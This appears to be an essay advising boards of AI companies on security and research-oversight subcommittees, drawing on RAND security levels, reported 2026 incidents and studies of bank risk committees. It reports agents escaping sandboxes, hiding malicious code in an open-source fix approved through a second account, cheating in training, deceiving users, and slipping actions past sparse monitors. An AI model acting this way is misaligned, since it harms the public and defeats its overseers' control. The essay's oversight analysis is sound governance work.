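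For this danger, a director should first ask how much of the agents' activity the monitors read. One of Anthropic's monitors read 25 percent of the important actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an agent took 50 harmful actions in that other traffic, and the monitor sampled each independently, it would have about a 10 percent chance of reading at least one.

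Tests can also show whether models break rules when they have the chance. OpenAI placed bait in a simulation of the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. A director should ask how many tests Astra was given. OpenAI's Critical level covers the danger of models breaking rules as well as misuse, while Anthropic covers that danger under its threshold for misaligned models.

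### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, each by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Typical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers; outside security tests | Not specified |
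| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in use by customers | 8 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief can steal a spare copy from a badly protected server instead of attacking a well-protected one.

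Limits on outgoing data can help protect a model's weights because the weights are so large. If they take up 2 terabytes and the servers that hold them can send out at most 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to get everything out, which gives the company time to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

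The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop even the strongest attackers, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state. RAND describes its lists as a starting point rather than a standard. When an executive says the company is "at SL3", a director should ask whether that means it has carried out the listed measures or has evidence that it can stop the attackers that level is meant to withstand.

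In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for SL5. Its references include US government standards for rooms that hold classified information.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws, so they fall somewhat short of SL3 as RAND defines it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop such states. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models but did not give a RAND level.

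Anthropic justified leaving out sophisticated insiders partly by arguing that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have an unfiltered model. It argued that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. That argument doesn't apply to a small expert team that needs only one copy. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could help such a team make new weapons, but it won't commit to meeting that standard alone.

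Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a different goal, which is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic could complete a strong majority of the list and still skip the hardest items, which may matter most against a state attacker. The board receives the unredacted roadmap, so directors can ask which improvements management expects to leave out.

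### A draft remit

Three members would be enough for the subcommittee. One should also sit on the main risk committee, so that someone hears both groups' discussions. Another should have defended an organization against state hackers, and the third should understand how AI agents behave in training and tests. *Too Busy to Monitor* (2021) argues that directors with several board seats may not give security enough time, so the company should limit the number of other boards that subcommittee members can join.

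The charter should require at least quarterly meetings, and the subcommittee should expect to meet more often. Price and Lankton (2017) found that most of the technology committees they studied at 23 Fortune 500 companies met more often than their charters required.

At each meeting, the head of security should report on break-ins, overdue repairs, exceptions to the rules and the results of attempts to steal the weights. The heads of safeguards and alignment should report on the other two dangers. The members should then spend half an hour alone with the head of security to ask whether anyone overruled her, what she asked for and didn't get, and which attack worries her most. RAND's SL4 requires a security team that can refuse to trade security for other goals, and if hers can't, she may not say so in front of the chief executive.

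The head of security runs many of the controls she reports on, so the subcommittee should also hire an outside team each year to try to steal the company's model weights. The team should report directly to the directors.

The subcommittee also needs measures with limits that it sets before seeing the results. The measures and limits below are suggestions. The first limit follows the stricter experts in RAND's report.

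| Danger | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | People who can copy the weights | 30 |
| Theft | Copies of the weights outside approved servers | 0 |
| Theft | Share of the weights a hired team gets out before staff notice | 1 percent |
| Misuse | Share of serious attack requests that get past every safeguard | Whatever the risk threshold allows, using the high end of the estimate |
| Misuse | Time from clear evidence of abuse to blocking the account | 24 hours |
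| Own agents | Tool use that no monitor reads, for models past a capability threshold | 0 |
| Own agents | Agents running without permission checks or an approved exception | 0 |
| Own agents | Time to stop an agent after a severe alert | 30 minutes |

If a result exceeds its limit, the responsible executive should explain why and give a date for fixing the problem. The subcommittee should report the result to the main committee, which decides whether to withhold approval for a model. Only the main committee should have this power, because if both groups could approve a release, management could take its request to the more lenient one.

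Some events can't wait for a meeting. The subcommittee's chair should hear within a day if the company learns or suspects that:

- someone has stolen weights or important research secrets, or tampered with a model
- someone has a stolen password or key that gives access to a restricted model
- a customer has used a model in a serious attack
- an agent has left its test environment or entered an outside system
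- a filter, monitor or log was not running when it should have been.

Anthropic's (2026) proposals for AI laws also count the theft of weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. US rules give a listed company four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material, according to *What cyber disclosures are telling shareholders in 2023* by the accounting firm EY (2023). Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on reports that staff have broken its scaling policy, and prompt notice if a report proves true and involves a material safety risk. A one-day deadline should start when an incident is suspected, since proof can take weeks.

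### One incident under this remit

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not get the models' weights or any customer data.

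Under the draft remit, the head of security would call the subcommittee's chair that day and would probably emphasize the 90-minute response time, which is very good. The chair should ask about the two weeks, why no alert went off, who else had found the flaw, and whether other suppliers used the same platform. The subcommittee is the right group to ask these questions, which are ordinary ones about theft.

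The next questions are about misuse. The head of safeguards should explain what the contractors asked the models to do and whether the logs are complete. Revoking the key would not recover any attack code the contractors wrote with Mythos Preview.

Here the incident overlaps with the main committee's work. According to the same commentary, an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters affected all traffic from its human feedback vendors and ended that month. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The contractors used the stolen key through a vendor's systems, so a director should ask whether their access also lacked biological filters.

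The subcommittee might have no biologist and no authority over biological risk, so its chair should pass the question to the main committee the same day. If she closed the case because staff had dealt with the stolen key in 90 minutes, the board might never ask the more important question.

### Do technology committees prevent breaches?

Most large companies don't have a separate committee for cybersecurity. EY (2024) found that 81 percent of Fortune 100 companies assigned cybersecurity oversight to the audit committee, up from 61 percent in 2018. Observational studies have compared ordinary companies with and without a technology or cybersecurity committee, mostly by counting data breaches. They don't measure theft of model weights or escapes by AI agents.

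The best-known study, *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016), examined breaches reported from 2005 to 2014 and found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report one in a given year. Most of the link came from young committees and outside attacks, and it weakened as committees became established. Share prices also seemed to fall less after an outside attack when the company had a committee, but investors may be reassured even by a committee that does nothing useful.

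A company can report only the breaches it knows about, so the finding doesn't show that committees cause breaches. Suppose two companies each suffer ten breaches. One detects four, and the other detects eight because its committee pushes it to look harder. The second company's record would show twice as many breaches, even though it is better run.

*Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) offers some support for this explanation. Among public companies breached between 2010 and 2021, those with technology committees identified breaches faster. The results are preliminary and do not yet account for the possibility that better-run companies both create committees and detect breaches sooner.

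A breach can also lead a company to create a committee. If both happen in the same year, they appear linked in the data even though the committee came second. Lankton, Price and Karim found a related pattern in a study of 189 companies, where those that had suffered a breach were more likely to write oversight of technology into their audit committee's charter. The American Accounting Association summarizes the study in *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*.

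The largest of these studies, Frank's doctoral dissertation *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, used 70,606 yearly company records from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In a simple comparison, most of the board arrangements she studied were associated with more breaches. When she compared each company with itself over time, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches.

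That method removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as being an attractive target. But it can make committees look more effective than they are. Suppose every company has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, committees have no effect, and companies create them only after a breach. Every company with a committee would then have had a breach just before creating it, and only a 2 percent yearly chance of one afterward. The committees would seem to have prevented breaches even though the risk had never changed. A convincing study would need companies that created committees for a reason unrelated to their own breaches, such as a new law.

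Executives may matter at least as much as directors. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise reported fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017. The effect of IT expertise may also depend on a company's size. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (2026) notes that large companies have more resources for security but also more bureaucracy and resistance to change.

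A board consultant may instead cite Diligent Institute's *Cybersecurity, audit, and the board* (2024), which compared the security ratings of 4,149 companies on a scale from 250 to 900. Both organizations behind it, Diligent and Bitsight, have a commercial interest. Diligent sells software to boards, and Bitsight sells the ratings and supplies data for Diligent's products.

| Companies | Number | Average rating | Share with an advanced rating |
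|---|---|---|---|
| With a specialized risk committee | 1,065 | 710 | 45 percent |
| With only an audit committee | 2,888 | 710 | 41 percent |
| With neither | 196 | 650 | 16 percent |

Companies with a specialized committee had barely better Bitsight cybersecurity ratings than companies with only an audit committee. Companies with neither had much worse ratings, but US stock exchanges require an audit committee, so many of these companies are probably in other countries and may differ in many other ways. The researchers also assumed that the audit committee handled cybersecurity at any company without a specialized committee. Bitsight bases its ratings on what it can observe from outside a company, so an AI company's directors would learn little from them about who can copy its model weights.

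Diligent Institute also reports that companies with a cybersecurity expert on the relevant committee averaged 700, compared with 580 where the expert sat elsewhere on the board. The 580 average appears to come from only two companies. The 700 average is slightly below the 710 average for all companies with such committees, so it isn't evidence that adding an expert helps.

An AI company may still have good reasons to create a subcommittee, but it shouldn't expect that alone to reduce breaches. If reported incidents rise in the first year, the directors should check whether staff are finding incidents that previously would have gone unnoticed before blaming the subcommittee or the head of security.

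### The case against a separate subcommittee

The main objection to a cybersecurity subcommittee is that it might treat a model's hacking ability as an information security problem and leave alignment to someone else. If an agent escaped, the subcommittee would reasonably ask for a stronger sandbox, but a stronger sandbox wouldn't show why the model tried to escape or whether its training had rewarded similar behavior.

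A test by AISI shows how closely the two problems are connected. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times, deliberately giving models internet access and removing their usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent chose the wrong target, hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to open-source software, and used a second account to approve its own change.

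A security specialist would call this an attack on the software supply chain. Anthropic treated it mainly as evidence about alignment and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the subjects of the company's August report as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report had no chapter on hacking, so a cybersecurity subcommittee that asked only for the chapter on its subject would have received nothing.

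The objection is strongest for the company's own agents and weakest for theft of model weights. Protecting weights takes specialized knowledge and a lot of detailed checking, but directors can do most of that checking without judging how a model thinks. Theft still isn't completely separate, because Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it makes misuse and distillation harder. A main committee that approves stronger filters should therefore ask the subcommittee whether security is strong enough for the added risk of theft.

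The subcommittee could reasonably take full responsibility for overseeing protection against theft. It should also check the sandboxes, access controls and monitors that contain the company's agents. The main committee should keep responsibility for alignment, for thresholds on hacking ability and for deciding whether a model is safe to release. After any escape, the two committees should hold a joint meeting with the heads of security and alignment, and one person should write a single account of what happened.

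A smaller company may not need the subcommittee. It can put a security expert on the main committee and set aside one long meeting each quarter to discuss theft. If the directors regularly run out of time to finish discussing the head of security's report, the company has a good reason to create a subcommittee.

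## What a subcommittee on advanced capabilities research would oversee

Security staff protect models that have already been built, while researchers decide how capable a model becomes and can create serious risks long before the company has anything to sell. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026, so a committee that reviewed only releases would not have discussed it.

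Companies do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Many of these tasks involve running code, so a model can act on real computers while it is still in training. Employees then use the model for their own work, sometimes with more access and fewer filters than customers get. If they use it to help build the next model, it could pass on its flaws, and its successors may improve faster than staff can test them.

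Company rules barely cover this period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for legal compliance, covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal deployment. thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

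Canceling a release doesn't end the risk. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model deceived users about what it had done. The company still hopes to train the same base model further, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A release committee would have nothing left to decide, but someone still has to judge whether the new training is safe.

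### Which decisions to review

A frontier company runs too many experiments for directors to review them all, so the subcommittee should concentrate on a few decisions that can greatly increase the danger. In the table, a "checkpoint" is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Decision | Evidence due before it |
|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Predicted test scores, and the capability thresholds the model may cross; results of attempts to break out of the training environment; the names of those who can stop the run |
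| Continue past a checkpoint | Actual scores beside the predictions; how often the model cheats or evades controls, and whether the rate is rising; every severe alert, with the response time |
| Give agents new access | The worst an agent could do with it; the share of its actions that monitors read; a test showing that staff can cut it off |
| Let AI do a larger share of the research | Mistakes and sabotage found when people recheck a sample of its work; whether staff could carry on without it |
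| Restart after a pause | The cause, the fix, and the result of an outsider's attempt to defeat the fix |

The company needs a rule for which training runs count as large. OpenAI said the main model in the Hugging Face breach was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule that covered only runs larger than any before could have missed it. A safer rule would include any run likely to produce a model above a capability threshold, whatever the model's size or purpose.

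The checkpoint reviews may be the most useful. When OpenAI reexamined a training run that contributed to that model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. A director without a technical background could see such a rise on a chart and ask why it was happening. But OpenAI found the pattern using monitors it had improved after the breach, so staff may not have had such a chart in June. The subcommittee should therefore require one before allowing a training run to continue.

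The subcommittee should be able to pause a run for up to two weeks, after which the main committee decides whether it resumes. If both committees could approve releases, management could choose the more lenient one, but sharing the power to pause avoids this because either committee can stop a run. A model's first internal deployment would still need the main committee's approval.

### Safety cases for training

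OpenAI has proposed a more formal version of this review, based on safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Safety cases are structured arguments long used in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

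*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The training team writes a case explaining how it will discourage bad behavior and contain and monitor the model. Another employee looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and the head or a vice president of research. Any one of these leaders can veto the run.

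A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run. The leader in charge answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

A director can easily check some of the technical guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that score a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns points for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from the monitors. A director can ask whether any grader in the run sees the reasoning. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and to set a rate at which the run is blocked.

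The dissent report is the best part of the proposal. The subcommittee should read the full report rather than management's summary, and it should choose who writes the report, since a team that picks its own critic can pick a lenient one. The veto is weaker than it sounds because everyone known to hold one is an executive, who may be unwilling to use it against colleagues who want the run to go ahead. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents but, according to the published account, has no vote.

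The guidelines also cover only RL training, not internal deployment. OpenAI partly addressed this in November, when it described one safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal deployment and another before public release.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that a model keeps changing while it trains. A case that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the sixth, so each one should expire at the next checkpoint. OpenAI was still putting the proposal into practice when it published it. thezvi isn't sure the proposal would be enough but thinks full implementation would be a huge improvement.

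### The pauses of 2026

Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume. The company also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned run while it gathered evidence about the model's behavior from smaller ones. It restarted the largest run on August 28, The Straits Times reports, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

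The second pause was wider. On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's rule allows only 30 minutes for the most severe alerts, though the company may have ranked this one lower. A subcommittee should ask how the alert was ranked, because either the ranking was wrong or somebody didn't follow the rule.

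OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and ended the 11-day pause on October 1.

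OpenAI largely judged for itself that it was ready to resume frontier AI training. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this.

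Anthropic said in late August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It later decided to delay pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. A fixed delay is easy to announce and for outsiders to check, but the company may be no safer when it ends. Directors should ask what conditions must be met by the end of the six weeks and what happens if they aren't.

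None of these accounts identifies a board body that took part. OpenAI did not say who ordered the August pause, and reports on the September pause attribute the halt and the restart to the company. Directors may well have been involved in private. They had the authority, because OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* put the processes guiding model development within the Safety and Security Committee's remit. But the briefings OpenAI promised that year concern major releases, which happen after training is over.

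Any responder on duty should be able to halt a run without asking for approval. Directors shouldn't take part in that decision, because an agent can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to reach one of them. After any escape, the subcommittee should vote on whether to restart, since a restart can nearly always wait a day. The Hugging Face breach came days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too early.

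### How much of the research AI does

The hardest decision to oversee is how much research a company hands over to AI, because the company makes it gradually. Researchers give a model slightly longer tasks each month, and after a year the model is doing much of the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Because the faster pace has to last for months, three months at that pace would produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before OpenAI could be sure it had reached the threshold.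 Anthropic's early-warning threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning does under human supervision. The figure was under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

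The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work. Anthropic was more confident than METR that the pace had not doubled.

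Anthropic's own models rated the tasks for the index, so their ratings may all contain the same error about what leading a task involves. A subcommittee could have people rate a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the models' ratings. A sample of that size would estimate a share of 26 percent to within about 6 percentage points, close enough to show whether the index is badly off.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. It can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, because OpenAI is describing the length of a task and Anthropic a share of all the work. A committee should choose its measures early and keep them, or each quarter it will see only the ones that look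 good.

Calvin included the 26 percent figure in his complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. If so, nobody will bring it to the board unless a rule requires it. Executives also have a strong reason not to slow down. According to thezvi, Anthropic's filing for a public offering described "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as central to the company's plans and claimed that the company would lose to rivals without it.

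The subcommittee could require a review whenever the share of work led by AI passes 25, 50 and 75 percent. Management would have to show how often people find serious errors in that work, and whether they are still checking as large a share of it as before. One manager should be responsible for the answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI has a research leader for self-improvement capabilities who reports to its head of safety. The spokesperson was disputing a report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team.

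### How biologists review dangerous experiments

Research can create dangers that need oversight before there is any product, as it has in biology. In 2011, two laboratories made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board examined the work only when the scientists were trying to publish it. The board asked them to leave out important details, then reversed itself after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. The viruses already existed when the board reviewed the work, so it could influence only what was published about them. An AI committee that first sees a model at its release is similarly late, because the model's capabilities already exist.

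The US government issued rules on "dual-use research of concern", work that could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The 2014 version for universities and other institutions required scientists to tell a review body if a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins. The body then decided whether the work might have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily or resist treatment. If the work was of concern, the institution had 90 days to send its funder a plan for reducing the risk, and had to review the plan every year. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal money. The government issued broader rules in 2024, and a presidential order in 2025 told officials to revise or replace them.

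The system works best when a project clearly matches the list. It relies on scientists to report their own work, and a list can't include a danger nobody has thought of. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the coronavirus, which wasn't among the 15 listed agents. The university's biosafety committee had approved the experiment, but officials at a federal institute that funded some of the laboratory's work learned about it from the press.

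In biology, a review body needed at least five members, and anyone who was involved in a project or had a direct financial interest in it had to withdraw from the decision on it. The separate committees that review genetic engineering under federal guidelines need at least two members with no other tie to the institution. A scientist with a conflict of interest may answer these committees' questions about her project but may not help decide on it.

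An AI company can copy the advance review, the yearly update and the right to answer questions without voting, but not the outside pressure, because no government funder can withdraw the money. The triggers should depend on what a model can do rather than on a fixed list.

### Who can judge the research

Recusal works in a university because a virologist can review a colleague's project without gaining much from it. At an AI company, the head of research has a stake in nearly every large training run, and so does anyone else who owns shares. If everyone with a conflict withdrew, nobody who understood the work would be left to review it. Most outside experts lead similar research at competitors, so they would be even worse choices.

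*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule that internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the response when a model reaches an alert level. Such a council understands the models and can act quickly, but it can't replace directors from outside management.

A company can instead pay outside experts, such as academics and former employees who have sold their shares. OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano shows that a board can find such people, though there are few of them. The subcommittee should pay them a fixed fee from its own budget. The contract should bar the expert from working for a competitor for about a year afterward, which will deter some good candidates. Experts who visit four times a year also see only what staff have prepared for them.

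Embedded evaluators see more because they work inside the company and can watch a run while it is happening. Anthropic has committed to having them without waiting for its rivals, although thezvi reads its filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. An evaluator with inside access can find weaknesses that a director couldn't find by reading a summary, such as those METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring. The main drawback is that evaluators who spend every day with a research team may come to think like the team, so they should rotate off after a year or two.

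The subcommittee could have three voting members, all independent directors, at least one of whom has trained large models. The head of research would present each case and leave before the vote. The embedded evaluators would send their findings directly to the chair. They would not vote, because a person who helps approve a run will find it harder to report later that the run has gone wrong.

### Delay and leaks

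Researchers will object that the review slows them down and spreads secrets. The complaint about delay has some basis. OpenAI said its stronger security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a rival that skips such work gains an advantage. Anthropic's leaders argue that a company has more influence over the industry when it is at the frontier, so delay could also reduce the influence of the more careful companies.

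But most of that delay came from repairing systems after something had gone wrong. A planned review causes much less delay. If staff write the safety case while they prepare the run, and the directors get it a week before the start date, a run that lasts months might begin a few days late. Training can continue during checkpoint reviews unless the charts look bad. Some delay is also intended, since the subcommittee exists partly to make sure safeguards are ready before a more capable model is.

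Leaks are the more serious problem, because a leak about a faster training method would help every competitor, including the careless ones. Directors' duty of confidentiality does not guarantee that they won't leak, since some employees leak despite owing the company the same duty.

The company can keep most of its secrets out of the papers it gives the subcommittee. To judge whether a run is safe, members need the predicted abilities, the rates of cheating, the gaps in monitoring and the results of escape attempts. They rarely need the training method. When they do, for example because a new method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, one expert can read the details in a secure room and tell the others what they mean for the risk. Management shouldn't decide alone what to withhold. The chair should see any item it wants to keep back and decide whether the vote can go ahead without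 it.

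## Whether separate committees improve oversight

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether subcommittees improve oversight at AI companies. Few of these companies have had even a main risk committee for long, and they publish little about what their committees do. The closest evidence comes from banks, some of which have had board risk committees since the 1990s. Researchers can measure the results by looking at the banks' share prices and bad loans.

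### Banks that had to create a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Some banks already met these requirements when the law passed and others did not, so researchers could compare the two groups.

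In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or a chief risk officer with the change at banks that already had them. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. They found no evidence in either comparison that the committee or the officer affected a bank's risk.

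*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes the results of 120 versions of the analysis, with measures of risk that included swings in a bank's share price and its share of bad loans. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the versions, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in the other 83 percent. The 14 percent is weaker evidence of higher risk than it may seem, because the versions reuse the same banks and similar measures and are far from 120 separate experiments.

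In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, an earlier version of the study, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) also found strong evidence that banks became less risky after the law passed. A bank that created a committee in 2012 could therefore have credited it with lowering risk over the next few years, although the committee had probably made no difference. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if it created a subcommittee in the same year that it improved its monitoring, because a drop in incidents wouldn't show which of the two had helped.

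### Banks that chose to have one

A bank that creates a risk committee only because the law requires it may put little effort into it, so voluntary committees are also worth studying. *Voluntary risk management committee formation* (Hines and Peters, 2015) compared financial institutions that chose to create a risk committee between 1994 and 2008 with institutions that never did. Hines and Peters found no consistent improvement in risk or profits soon after the committees were formed. They thought the results fit better with committees being largely symbolic, a way for an institution to look responsible.

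These comparisons are hard to interpret because the institutions that created committees were already different. They tended to have more debt, more mergers and poorer financial reporting, but also more independent boards. If heavily indebted institutions create committees more often, committees will be associated with high risk even if they help, while more frequent adoption by careful boards would make committees appear to lower risk even if they have no effect. The studies of technology committees and data breaches have the same problem.

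Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, got more encouraging results by measuring how powerful a bank's risk staff were. They scored 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among its five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has an independent director who has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than average.

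The main measure of risk was a bank's average loss in share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which was 4.7 percent for the typical bank. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score went with a loss 5.4 to 13.2 percent smaller, depending on the method. The larger figure would reduce the typical loss from 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

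The study offers stronger support for a powerful chief risk officer than for a risk committee, and it does not examine subcommittees. Many of the committees also lacked relevant experience. In about 69 percent of the yearly records, none of the committee's independent directors had worked in finance.

The link may also partly reflect banks' attitudes to risk, since a cautious bank may both avoid dangerous bets and give its risk officer more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that these attitudes are hard to change. In the years after Russia's 1998 financial crisis, the banks that had suffered the worst losses during it did not strengthen their risk controls more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli's further tests suggested that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole link, but they accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

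### Why a useful committee might not lower risk

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why do Bank Boards have Risk Committees?*, also found that creating a committee did not lower a bank's risk on average, but they argue that it can still be valuable. Directors of a simple bank can judge most of its risks from the accounts, but directors of a large, complex one depend on specialized estimates such as value-at-risk, and somebody has to check that those estimates are reliable. Because banks make money by taking risks, directors who trust the estimates may reasonably let the bank take more risk, provided it earns enough in return.

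Their later results fit this argument fairly well. Among banks that created a risk committee before the law required it, those with more risk expertise on the committee had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. They found no comparable benefit among banks that created a committee after the law passed. They also interviewed 14 chairs of bank risk committees, who said they got information directly from the chief risk officer and asked for more when they needed it. However, a chair is unlikely to tell an interviewer that her committee simply approves management's decisions, and these chairs said they seldom disagreed with management about risk policy.

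This argument is less comforting for AI companies, because a good committee might make directors confident enough to release a model they would otherwise have held back, and the public would bear most of the extra danger. This is another reason for directors to set the risk threshold before they see the model.

Risk committees may still be useful at AI companies despite the results of the bank studies. Many of the banks required to create one were probably simple lenders with little need for it. A frontier AI company is much more like the complex banks, because its accounts contain almost no information about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The studies also mostly measure losses to shareholders, and none measures harm to the public on the scale that AI companies worry about.

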